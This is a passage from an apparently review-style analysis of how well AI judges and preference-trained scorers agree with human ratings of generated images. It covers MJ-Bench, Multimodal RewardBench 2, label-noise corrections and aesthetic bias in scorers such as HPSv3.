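Each scorer returns only one number, so only the judges can be compared by attribute. GPT-4o's ratings correlated most strongly with people's on object adherence (0.501), followed by composition (0.467), anatomy (0.398), aesthetics (0.376), artifacts (0.349) and style (0.337). Claude's correlation was also highest on objects (0.467) and lowest on style (0.336). Both judges agreed with people more on what is in the picture than on how it looks. The paper says that GPT-4o beat the other judges on every task, but Claude had a slightly higher correlation on artifacts, at 0.361.

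Parthasarathy and colleagues then examined how each rater's ratings correlate with one another. Two ratings correlate strongly if, for example, a person who prefers an image's anatomy usually also prefers the image overall. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings of every attribute except object adherence, and the correlation with aesthetics was among the strongest. People also tended to prefer the same image for composition and object adherence.

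GPT-4o's overall ratings also correlated with its aesthetic ratings, but its ratings of individual attributes barely correlated with one another. Claude's overall ratings correlated strongly with its ratings of object adherence, while people's correlated more with style and artifacts. Claude's aesthetic ratings also correlated with its anatomy ratings, and its composition ratings with its object adherence ratings. The paper infers that people rate images through complex relationships between attributes, and that the models have not learned to reason about them as people do.

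The difference in procedure could explain much of this pattern. People saw all seven questions on one screen, while the judges answered each question separately. Someone who likes a picture tends to rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect, and seeing the questions together makes this easier. A judge asked about anatomy without having been asked about beauty has less opportunity to do this. GPT-4o's weak correlations might even be an advantage, if they mean that it distinguished between the attributes.

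Noise in the judge's ratings would also weaken the correlations. If two attributes had a true correlation of 0.6, and half the variation in a judge's ratings of each were random error, the measured correlation would be 0.3. GPT-4o agreed with people only moderately on every attribute, so its ratings may well contain that much error. Asking GPT-4o all seven questions at once, and asking it each question several times, would help separate these explanations from a real difference in how it rates images.

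The paper suggests that object adherence may matter relatively little to people, but the correlation could be low even if objects matter to them. If both images in a pair contain the tiger and the flowers, a rater will mark them equal on objects and choose between them on other grounds, even if a missing tiger would have decided the choice. VQAScore's result also makes it doubtful that the prompt mattered little to people, since VQAScore measures prompt faithfulness and predicted their overall ratings nearly as well as ImageReward did.

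These are also correlations between answers, so they do not show what caused the overall rating. Claude gave its overall verdict in a separate request, without seeing its own marks for objects. To find out whether objects influence Claude's verdict, researchers would need to change the objects in an image and keep everything else the same.

### Four simple tests

For four of the attributes, Parthasarathy and colleagues built separate tests in which they controlled the right answer. Each test shows the model one image at a time. The model answers yes or no in three tests and rates the image from 1 to 10 in the aesthetic test. A human evaluator took a random subset of each test. The researchers also trained versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on different mixes of data, and the table includes the best version for each test.

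| Rater | Composition | Style | Anatomy | Aesthetics (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 99% | 79% | 78.2% | 0.671 |
| Best trained LLaVA | 91.2% | 81.8% | 57.6% | 0.847 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 61.8% | 51.6% | 0.583 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.0% | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 61.0% | 47.7% | 0.586 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4% | 62.7% | 47.8% | 0.037 |
| Pixtral 12B | 46.6% | 55.7% | 51.2% | −0.053 |
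| LLaVA before this training | 52.0% | 57.2% | 50.0% | −0.010 |

**Composition.** This test measures whether a judge can identify if one household object is left of, right of, above or below another. The researchers took the outlines of two products from an Amazon collection, placed them in the chosen arrangement and used FLUX to fill in the picture. They then used another model to check that both objects were recognisable. The judge receives the image with a description that may give the wrong direction, and classifies the two as matching or not.

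GPT-4o's 75.2% on composition does not support the paper's introduction, which describes composition as easy for the models, or its conclusion, which says they perform well on it. Guessing gives about 50% on a yes-or-no question, so GPT-4o did as well as someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest. GPT-4o made about 25 errors for each one the human made. Claude scored 71.0%, or 74.0% in the appendix of the extended version, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were not far above guessing. The trained LLaVA's 91.2% shows that a model can learn the task from examples, but people who use GPT-4o as a judge do not normally train it first.

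**Style.** The researchers made 10,000 images in each of six styles (anime, art, Disney, Midjourney, realism and scenery) and asked whether each image matched the style in its prompt. All five judges scored between 55.7% and 62.7%, against 79% for the human. The paper's introduction lists style among the easy tasks, but its key findings list it among the tasks models struggle with, which fits the scores better. The labels cause part of the difficulty, because scenery is more a subject than a style and a picture in the Midjourney style can also be realistic. The human's errors probably include many images that deserve two labels.

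**Anatomy.** The researchers posed a 3D model of the human body. In half of the 50,000 images, the joints are at normal angles, and in the other half, at least one bends in a way that a real joint cannot. The question is whether the body looks anatomically correct.

No judge did meaningfully better than guessing. Since half the bodies are distorted, GPT-4o's 51.6% accuracy means that it labeled distorted bodies as distorted only about 3 percentage points more often than normal ones. For the human evaluator, the difference was about 56 points. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to dynamic poses. The judges marked a figure kicking a football and a runner seen from below as impossible, though both poses are normal. They seem to have rejected these poses because they were unusual.

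The researchers suspected that the models' image encoders were responsible, because the encoders learned from captions, which mostly name objects. They asked the judges to write down the joint angles before giving a verdict. The angles were reasonable, but accuracy was still 46% for GPT and Gemini and 54% for Claude. The judges apparently could not use the angles to reach a correct verdict. A list of permitted angles might help, but the study did not test this.

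Training did not help either. The LLaVA version that scored 57.6% had no anatomy images in its training mix, according to the appendix. Versions whose mix was one-fifth anatomy images scored only 51% to 53%. The 57.6% may be partly due to luck, because dozens of versions were tested.

GPT-4o may still notice bad anatomy in ordinary generated images. On the human-rated pairs, its anatomy ratings correlated with people's at 0.398, slightly better than its aesthetic ratings did. The faults in those pairs, such as missing parts and misshapen objects, differ from those in the test, and a judge can notice a missing arm without knowing how far a knee bends. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) uses a newer judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to pass or fail generated people, whose typical faults include extra fingers and malformed faces.

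**Aesthetics.** The correct answers in this test are a model's scores. The researchers generated 50,000 FLUX images from the captions of ordinary photographs and scored them with *AesExpert* (2024), a family of open models trained on people's comments about how images look. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with these scores at 0.583, not far below the human evaluator's 0.671. Claude's correlation was 0.257 and Gemini's was 0.037.

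The trained LLaVA reached 0.847, well above the human. This suggests that AesExpert's scores are an imperfect measure of human taste and that LLaVA may have learned AesExpert's particular tendencies. AesExpert's developers also used a GPT model to refine the human comments before training, which may have brought its scores closer to the preferences of OpenAI's models and so helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini against Claude and Gemini. One strong generator made all the images, so they are rather similar in quality. A low correlation here is therefore weak evidence that a judge cannot tell a beautiful picture from an ugly one.

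Success on the simple tests also did not carry over to ordinary images. One trained LLaVA scored 87.4% on the composition test, 12 points more than GPT-4o. But on the human-rated pairs, its composition ratings had almost no correlation with people's (−0.013), while GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.467. A developer who chose between them by composition test score would therefore have picked the worse judge of composition in ordinary images. LLaVA was poor at comparing two images to begin with, which probably explains much of its low correlation.

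## Agreement with human choices on larger benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* used one person's verdict per image pair and judges from 2024. Larger benchmarks use better-checked labels, newer judges and newer image generators. Scorers match or beat most judges on images like those the scorers were trained on. But the best judges agree with people about 75% of the time on images from recent generators, while the main scorers agree with people at most about 60% of the time.

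### MJ-Bench

*MJ-Bench* (2024) tests whether a rater can recognise a particular fault. Each item has a prompt, a good image and a bad image, with a checkable reason for preferring the good one. Three parts measure accuracy on these pairs, and a fourth checks whether raters give equal scores to images of people of different ages, races and genders.

To test prompt faithfulness, which the paper calls alignment, the open model LLaVA-NeXT-34B selected pairs from three public data sets. The pairs contain mistakes in objects, attributes, actions, positions or counts. People then checked every selected pair and could remove bad ones, but they could not recover pairs whose mistakes the model had missed. The test may therefore lack the mistakes that are hardest for AI models to detect.

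To build the safety pairs, the researchers had GPT-3.5 remove the one or two most toxic words from prompts for violent, shocking or disgusting images. The image generator SDXL made an image from each version, and the image from the milder prompt counts as the better one. Other safety pairs set a sexual image against a copy with the offending area covered. To create visual defects, the researchers blurred generated images and real photographs of people, or had a model redraw a hand, face or limb in distorted form.

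The table gives accuracy in per cent for the main scorers and the four commercial judges.

| Rater | Kind | Faithfulness, ties as errors | Faithfulness, ties left out | Safety, ties left out | Defects, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | scorer | 47.3 | 70.1 | 41.3 | 93.5 |
| Gemini Ultra | judge | 67.2 | 69.0 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4V | judge | 66.1 | 67.0 | 97.6 | 96.5 |
| ImageReward | scorer | 50.9 | 64.7 | 38.7 | 81.8 |
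| PickScore | scorer | 58.8 | 64.6 | 42.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | judge | 61.5 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | judge | 57.1 | 55.9 | 78.9 | 70.4 |

HPSv2.1 ranks first of 21 raters on faithfulness and GPT-4o tenth when ties are left out, but HPSv2.1 falls to ninth and GPT-4o rises to third when ties count as errors. Dividing a rater's score with ties counted as errors by its score with ties left out gives the share of pairs on which it made a choice. By this calculation, HPSv2.1 tied on about 33% of pairs, ImageReward on 21%, PickScore on 9% and GPT-4o on 2%.

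Scorers almost never give two images exactly the same number, so a pair is counted as tied when its scores differ by less than a set threshold. MJ-Bench reports that HPSv2.1's accuracy dropped sharply as this threshold rose, and interprets the drop as a sign of noisy predictions. The drop may be partly due to scale, because HPSv2.1's scores usually lie much closer together than PickScore's. The same threshold would therefore produce more ties for HPSv2.1 even if both scorers were equally confident.

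Counting each tie as half a point is a reasonable compromise, since a rater forced to guess would be right about half the time. With ties counted this way, HPSv2.1 scores 63.6%, PickScore 63.3%, GPT-4o 62.3% and ImageReward 61.6%. These four scores are nearly equal and slightly below those of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4V.

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude 3 Opus scores 57.1% on faithfulness when ties count as errors and 55.9% when ties are left out. These figures can't describe the same verdicts, because removing errors can't lower accuracy. The two columns probably come from different runs.

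The scorers' safety results are below the 50% expected from guessing, but this is probably weak evidence that they prefer violent images. If the raters received the original, toxic prompt, the unsafe image would fit it better, and a scorer that rewards faithfulness to the prompt would prefer that image. The results of two simpler scorers support this explanation. CLIP, which measures only the match with the prompt, got 33.3%, and an aesthetics predictor that ignores the prompt got 53.6%. GPT-4o got 100%, but it chose between the images in only about 35% of safety pairs and declared the rest tied.

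GPT-4o was right almost every time on visual defects. It performed close to chance on impossible joint angles in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, but blurring and badly redrawn hands are much easier to see, and here it could compare the damaged image with an undamaged one. The aesthetics predictor reached 92.5% on these pairs without reading the prompt, so the task requires little more than noticing that one picture looks worse.

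These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The version of *MJ-Bench* published at NeurIPS in 2025 adds two parts, composition and visualization, for a total of six. Its abstract repeats the main conclusions that GPT-4o is the best rater on average and that scorers beat open judges on faithfulness and image quality.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

MJ-Bench's pairs isolate single faults, many of them artificial. The text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (Hu et al., CVPR 2026) is closer to ordinary use. Its 1,000 pairs come from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and its prompts test skills including composition, reasoning, creativity and text rendering. Three professional annotators rated their overall preference for each pair on a seven-point scale, and the majority decided the label.

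Hu and colleagues' filter for easy pairs used 18 verdicts on each pair, two from each of nine judges, so at least 17 had to agree to meet its 90% threshold. The judges included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but also weak open models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy is close to guessing. Verdicts from such a mixed group should rarely agree this closely except on obvious pairs.

The filter probably lowers the judges' accuracy more than the scorers', so any lead that judges have on RewardBench 2 would probably be larger on unfiltered pairs. In a hypothetical set where 40% of pairs are obvious, a judge might get 98% of the obvious pairs and 70% of the others right, and a scorer 80% and 60%. The judge would then lead by 13 points on the full set (81% to 68%) but by only 10 after the obvious pairs are removed.

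But the filter ran before people had judged the pairs, so it also removed pairs on which nearly all the judges made the same mistake. If all nine judges chose a glossy portrait over a plainer picture that people would have preferred, the annotators never saw that pair. RewardBench 2 may therefore understate the biases that judges share.

The table shows the accuracy of selected raters on the text-to-image pairs.

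| Rater | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | judge | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | judge | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | judge, open | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | judge | 60.3 |
| HPSv3 | scorer | 60.2 |
| PickScore | scorer | 58.6 |
| VQAScore | scorer | 58.3 |
| HPSv2 | scorer | 54.7 |
| ImageReward | scorer | 54.0 |
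| CLIPScore | scorer | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | judge, open | 50.4 |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. GPT-4o, HPSv3, PickScore and VQAScore are therefore roughly level, much as GPT-4o and PickScore were in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*. CLIPScore may be no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lead every scorer by far more than chance could explain.

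Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models. They report that it agreed with human choices 59% of the time on average across four tasks, which include image editing and reasoning. On text-to-image pairs alone, it agreed 60.3% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another on more than 90% of the same pairs.

Agreement also depends on how researchers extract a verdict from a model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 50.4% when asked to compare two images in words. VQAScore, which in this test used the same model's probability of answering "yes", got 58.3%. Position bias may explain part of the gap, because each pair appears in both orders and a judge that always chose the first image would get exactly 50%. Training on human preferences seems to have added little over using the "yes" probability. HPSv3, which had that training, scored only two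 points more than VQAScore. Hu and colleagues list it as also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though HPSv3's own paper names the predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B.

All the leading judges did worse when the same generator had made both images. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 79.7% on pairs from different generators and 70.4% on pairs from the same one. GPT-5's fell from 75.6% to 66.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 71.0% to 59.1%. Two images from one generator tend to have similar strengths and faults, so choosing between them depends on finer details. Accuracy is therefore likely to be nearer the higher figure when ranking generators, and nearer the lower one when picking the best of several attempts or training a generator by comparing its own outputs.

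Asking the same judge repeatedly does not help much. Hu and colleagues collected up to nine verdicts per comparison and took the majority. Averaged over the four tasks, this raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by only about one point and did not help the Qwen3-VL models. A majority vote would have removed many of the errors if most were random, so the judges mostly make the same errors each time.

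### The in-domain advantage

Scorers appear much more accurate on tests that resemble their training data. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports the same raters' accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on the test set of HPDv3, the data set Ma and colleagues built for HPSv3. The judges' figures below are for plain pairwise comparison. The written criteria that the paper proposes raise these figures by 1.7 to 5.1 points.

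| Rater | Kind | HPDv3 test (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | scorer | 76.9 | 60.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | judge | 76.6 | 75.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | judge | 72.4 | 70.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | judge, open | 67.2 | 57.6 | 9.6 |
| PickScore | scorer | 65.6 | 58.6 | 7.0 |
| ImageReward | scorer | 58.6 | 54.0 | 4.6 |

HPSv3, a scorer with 7 billion parameters, matches one of Google's strongest models on the HPDv3 test, where the image pairs come from the same source as HPSv3's training data. On RewardBench 2, HPSv3 scores 15 points lower than the Google model.

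Every rater in the table does worse on RewardBench 2, so part of HPSv3's drop reflects a harder test. PickScore and ImageReward, which did not train on HPDv3, lost about six points on average. If the added difficulty lowered HPSv3's score by the same amount, its in-domain advantage accounts for the other 11 points. This estimate is rough because a harder test does not affect all raters equally, as Qwen3-VL-8B's larger drop shows.

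An in-domain test closely resembles the scorer's training data. The images come from the same generators, so the scorer has learned which visual features tend to win among them. The annotators also followed the same instructions, so it has learned how they weigh beauty against the match with the prompt. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to consider more than the match with the prompt, whereas RewardBench 2's annotators rated faithfulness explicitly before giving their overall preference. A scorer that has learned the first group's priorities will therefore sometimes disagree with the second group's choices.

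Hu and colleagues mainly emphasize that several scorers were trained on images from generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era and may be less accurate on images from more capable generators. This explanation fits ImageReward and HPSv2 well. It is less convincing for HPSv3, whose training images include some from FLUX.1-dev, so different standards among the annotators probably matter too.

Kao and colleagues found a similar reversal with another judge, Gemini-3-Flash. HPSv3 agreed with human choices more often than Gemini-3-Flash on HPSv3's test (74.0% to 65.6%) but less often on RewardBench 2 (59.4% to 70.8%). Gemini-3-Flash did worse on HPSv3's test, even though most raters find it easier, which suggests that HPDv3's labels partly reflect tastes that the judge's ratings do not.

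PickScore also seems to have an in-domain advantage, although an apparent error in Kao and colleagues' table hides it. The table lists PickScore at 63.8% and HPSv2 at 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, but the two figures look swapped, since Kirstain and colleagues reported the same 70.5% for PickScore. On RewardBench 2, Kao and colleagues measured PickScore at 57.4%. The 13-point drop somewhat overstates the advantage because Kirstain and colleagues gave half a point for some ties.

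ImageReward has hardly any advantage on its own test. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement with human choices of 65.1% for ImageReward, 65.7% for HPSv2, 66.8% for HPSv3 and 61.6% for PickScore. HPSv3 trained on some of ImageReward's data, but HPSv2 did not. Inconsistent labels could explain why such different scorers got similar results, and the size of that effect can be estimated.

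### Newer judges

In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several newer judges, all of which compared images in pairs and wrote out their reasoning. Besides RewardBench 2, they used GenAI-Bench, a set of about 1,700 pairs from GenAI Arena, a 2024 evaluation platform. This set is unrelated to the GenAI-Bench on which VQAScore selected images. The researchers removed ties and pairs in which people had marked both images as bad. The last column covers pairs whose labels three experts had confirmed.

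| Rater | Kind | RewardBench 2 (%) | GenAI-Bench (%) | GenAI-Bench, confirmed labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | judge | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | judge, open | 72.7 | 66.2 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | judge | 70.8 | 65.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | judge | 67.5 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | judge, open | 66.3 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
| HPSv3 | scorer | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| PickScore | scorer | 57.6 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
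| HPSv2 | scorer | 55.0 | 68.8 | 78.1 |

All five judges beat all three scorers on RewardBench 2, but the scorers beat every judge except Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI-Bench. The scorer HPSv2 is only a few points better than guessing on RewardBench 2, yet it beats GPT-5.4 by more than four points on GenAI-Bench. Whether judges or scorers do better therefore depends on the benchmark.

Open judges have improved quickly. Qwen3.5-397B scored 72.7% on RewardBench 2, compared with the 70.5% Hu and colleagues measured for GPT-5, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored six points above their figure for GPT-4o. Progress among commercial models is less clear. GPT-5.4 scored 67.5%, lower than GPT-5, but the gap is close to the margin of error and the two papers may have used different instructions.

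The 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro may not be a new measurement, because it is identical to Hu and colleagues' figure for Gemini 3 Pro. Kan and colleagues' figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro on image editing (74.9%) also matches the Gemini 3 Pro figure for that task. The 75.1% in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* appears to be independent. Either way, the two versions are about equally accurate. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models.

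Kan and colleagues' results also show that preference training can improve an already good judge on one benchmark without improving it on another. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model trained on human preferences across several image and video tasks. In Hu and colleagues' test, the original version beat its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 9.4 points. The newer version that Kan and colleagues tested, built on Qwen3.5-9B, scored 5.9 points above its base model on GenAI-Bench but 8.4 points below it on RewardBench 2. A variant that reasons before it answers scored 9.5 points above the base model on GenAI-Bench and about the same on RewardBench 2. Preference training seems to have taught these models the preferences in older data, which helped a weak judge on both kinds of test but a stronger one only on the older pairs.

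Two judges of similar overall accuracy may still disagree about which training method is better. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the generator FLUX.2 with PickScore and another with their own preference scorer. They then had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compare each copy with the original, using the judging instructions from RewardBench 2. Gemini preferred the PickScore copy to the original 46.1% of the time and the other copy 50.7% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 51.7% and 41.7%. PickScore was therefore the better training method according to GPT-5.4 but the worse one according to Gemini. Human voters rated only later versions of the generator, so their votes cannot show which judge was right.

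### How noisy labels limit accuracy

Human labels contain errors too. An annotator may click on the wrong image, overlook a missing object or have unusual taste. If most people would prefer the first image but the only annotator chose the second, a judge that picks the first is marked wrong.

Let a be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the image that most people would prefer, and let q be the share on which the label does. If their errors are independent, the judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

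measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

A judge that is right 90% of the time, tested against labels that are right 80% of the time, scores

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

or 74%. Even a perfect judge would score only 80%. Noise also makes raters look more alike. With 80% correct labels, a true difference of ten points between two judges shrinks to six.

This helps to explain the results on ImageReward's test. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. If each annotator is independently right with the same probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.653, so q is about 0.78. If one annotator supplied each label, a perfect scorer would get only about 78% on this test. HPSv3's measured 66.8% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 80%, ImageReward's 65.1% to about 77%, and the 57.1% that Su and colleagues measured for ordinary CLIP to about 63%. The true gap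 between CLIP and HPSv3 would then be almost twice the measured gap.

The assumption of independent errors matters because annotators and raters may share a weakness, such as overlooking the same wrong count in a beautiful picture. In the example above, the judge's measured accuracy would be 90% if all its mistakes fell on pairs with wrong labels, and 70% if none did. A scorer trained on the same annotators' choices is especially likely to share their mistakes, so noisy labels can lower an outside judge's measured accuracy more than an in-domain scorer's.

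Kan and colleagues noticed wrong labels and mismatched images in GenAI-Bench, so they had three experts judge the pairs again and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. With these confirmed labels, seven of the eight raters in the table above gained 8 to 11 points, and Qwen3.5-9B gained about 7. Some of the gain must come from easier pairs, because experts are most likely to agree when one image is clearly better. The scorers still led most of the judges, so faulty labels do not explain that lead.

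Label noise explains much less of the shortfall on RewardBench 2. Filtering somewhat inflates its annotators' 95.3% agreement, but few of the majority labels are probably wrong. Even if 5% were, the 74.4% scored by Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge in that study, would correspond to a true accuracy of only about 77%. The model chose the other image on roughly a quarter of the pairs where people have a clear preference.

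## Preference for conventional beauty, polish and cheerful faces

Most preference-trained scorers show some degree of aesthetic bias, a tendency to rate attractive or polished images higher when neither the prompt nor the question gives a reason to. HPSv3 shows it most strongly. The evidence on judges is thinner and more mixed. Accuracy on preference pairs measures how often a rater disagrees with people, but not what kind of image it wrongly favours. Researchers can test for aesthetic bias by using prompts that ask for something other than an attractive picture, because a biased rater will then often choose the wrong image.

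### Prompts for unpolished images

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, started with 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion, from the annotation guidelines of VisionReward, a scorer that rates each quality separately. A language model then rewrote the caption to ask for what the guidelines describe as bad on those qualities. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one. Each rater received both pictures with the rewritten caption and had to pick the picture that fitted it. The correct choice was nearly always the unpolished picture.

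One rewritten prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture with little background detail. HPSv3 scored the picture that matched this description 0.17 and the clean picture 11.56.

The table shows how often each model chose correctly. It includes the first version of HPS and MPS, another preference-trained scorer.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | image-text model, no preference training | 96.5 |
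| CLIP | image-text model, no preference training | 91.3 |
| GPT-5-Chat | judge | 85.3 |
| PickScore | scorer | 85.1 |
| HPS (first version) | scorer | 83.5 |
| ImageReward | scorer | 76.2 |
| MPS | scorer | 70.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | scorer | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | scorer | 38.1 |

ImageReward is a modified BLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2 are modified versions of CLIP, so the results for BLIP and CLIP matter most for explaining the others. BLIP did 20 points better than ImageReward, which suggests that the rewritten prompts were not too complicated for models of this kind. The underlying model could identify which picture fitted the prompt, and training on people's choices made it less likely to score that picture higher.

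HPSv3's accuracy is well below 50%, the result of guessing, and its errors lean towards the clean picture. This suggests a preference for polished images, because if preference training had only harmed the model's ability to read prompts, accuracy would move towards 50%. ImageReward's accuracy alone cannot show whether training gave it such a preference or only made it worse at reading prompts. HPSv3 also has no exact control in this test, because its developers started from Qwen2-VL-7B, which the comparison does not include.

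The order of the scorers fits what is known about their training data. PickScore and the first HPS, which learned from the choices of people using image generators, did best. These users would probably choose a blurred picture if they had asked for one. ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 learned mainly from annotators judging images made from other people's prompts. The amount of training data may also matter. The first HPS had far less than its successors, so it may have stayed closer to CLIP.

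A language model supplied the correct answers in this test, and its verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.80. That means 90% agreement if the two possible answers are equally common, and more if one dominates. Labeling errors at this rate cannot explain HPSv3's low accuracy. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, its measured accuracy of 38.1% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 35%.

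A more serious limit is that the unpolished picture is the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, or more, as implied by CLIP's accuracy and F1 score (a measure calculated from correct choices, misses and false alarms). A rater that always chose the unpolished picture would therefore score about 90% without reading the prompt. This makes the high scores in the table less impressive, but it doesn't explain the low ones.

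Some of PickScore's 29-point lead over HPSv2.1 may come from the two scorers' opposite style preferences rather than from greater sensitivity to the prompt. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that PickScore favours dim lighting, simple composition and muted colours, while HPSv2 favours bright, detailed and vivid images. Many of the rewritten prompts specify the qualities that PickScore seems to favour.

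Guo and colleagues also report AUROC, a measure on which random scores get 0.5 regardless of how the right answers are distributed. BLIP scored 0.888, PickScore 0.713, ImageReward 0.709, HPSv2.1 0.534 and HPSv3 0.385. PickScore's lead over ImageReward almost disappears, but BLIP is still far ahead and HPSv3 still does worse than chance. A better-balanced test would also show each pair with the plain caption, so that a scorer that always preferred the same kind of picture would be right only 50% of the time.

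### Angry faces, spoiled photographs and paintings

Polished and unpolished pictures differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues ran a narrower test on emotion. They used Google's image model Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people and then edit each one to show anger, fear or sadness while keeping everything else the same. The scorers received a prompt describing the negative emotion and had to choose between the edited picture and the happy original. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

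| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| HPSv2 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| ImageReward | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPSv3 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

When the prompt asked for an angry person, HPSv3 gave the smiling one a higher score about four times out of five. BLIP's lower result on fear suggests that fearful faces were harder to recognise, but its results on anger and sadness leave little doubt that those emotions were visible. The wrong answer was always the unedited picture, so damage from editing could have lowered the negative faces' scores. This damage is unlikely to explain much, since HPSv2 also judges image quality and still scored the sad face higher 88% of the time.

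For the next test, Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 search an image collection for real photographs with deliberate flaws such as blur or extreme exposure. GPT-5.4-Mini checked the results and wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style and the other only its content. A generator made a clean picture from the content-only caption. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the generated picture against the caption that included the style.

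Across 2,928 photographs, HPSv3 scored the clean picture an average of 5.90 points higher than the unpolished one. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 points for a class called "Analog Degradation". These gaps are very large, since most HPSv3 scores lie between 0 and 15. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a 5.90-point lead implies a probability of more than 99% that the clean picture is preferred. Part of the gap might arise because HPSv3 scores generated images higher than photographs. But Guo and colleagues report that the gap remained large when the unpolished pictures came from Nano Banana or GPT-Image, so this explains at most part of it.

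They also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a research collection of artworks, against factual captions. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would put them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's public leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. The paintings' content was recognisable, since BLIP's score for how well the paintings matched their captions was 0.996 and fell to 0.086 when the researchers shuffled the captions.

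The comparison with the leaderboard is weaker evidence than the paired tests. HPSv3's scores are comparable only for the same prompts, and the generators on the leaderboard were given different ones. Paintings are also unlike most of HPSv3's training data. Guo and colleagues reply that generators can now imitate these styles, and that low scores will steer them away from doing so whatever the cause. This is a fair point about the effect of low scores, but it does not show that a preference for beauty causes them.

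Other researchers have reported the same problem with HPSv3. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a prompt for a black-and-white picture of a White House hallway, for which HPSv3 scored a colour image higher (10.95) than a black-and-white one (9.28). *HPSv3++* (2026), which presents a modified version of the scorer, reports that HPSv3 gives high scores to some off-topic images. These are selected examples and do not show how often such errors occur.

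### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues studied a bias that can arise with ordinary prompts. They asked whether a more attractive face leads people, and the scorers trained on people's choices, to rate an image higher.

Their 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces, by "image fidelity/quality" under one instruction and by "aesthetic preference" under the other. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. After ranking, they rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face seemed, from 0 to 100. The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set. Neither contained a generator's mistakes, so a fair ranking by fidelity should have depended little on attractiveness.

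Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) or fidelity (p = 0.0018). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if attractiveness had no effect. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction, but the evidence for that difference (p = 0.028) is only suggestive for a study of this size and far from conclusive. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the tasks is another weakness, because a person who had ranked a face highly may then have rated it as more attractive to be consistent.

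To test the scorers, the researchers used an image-editing model to change one facial attribute at a time in 100 celebrity photographs. They edited 40 attributes, including hair colour, age and attractiveness, at four randomly chosen strengths each, producing 16,000 images. Every scorer received the same caption, "a photo of a face", and the researchers measured how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

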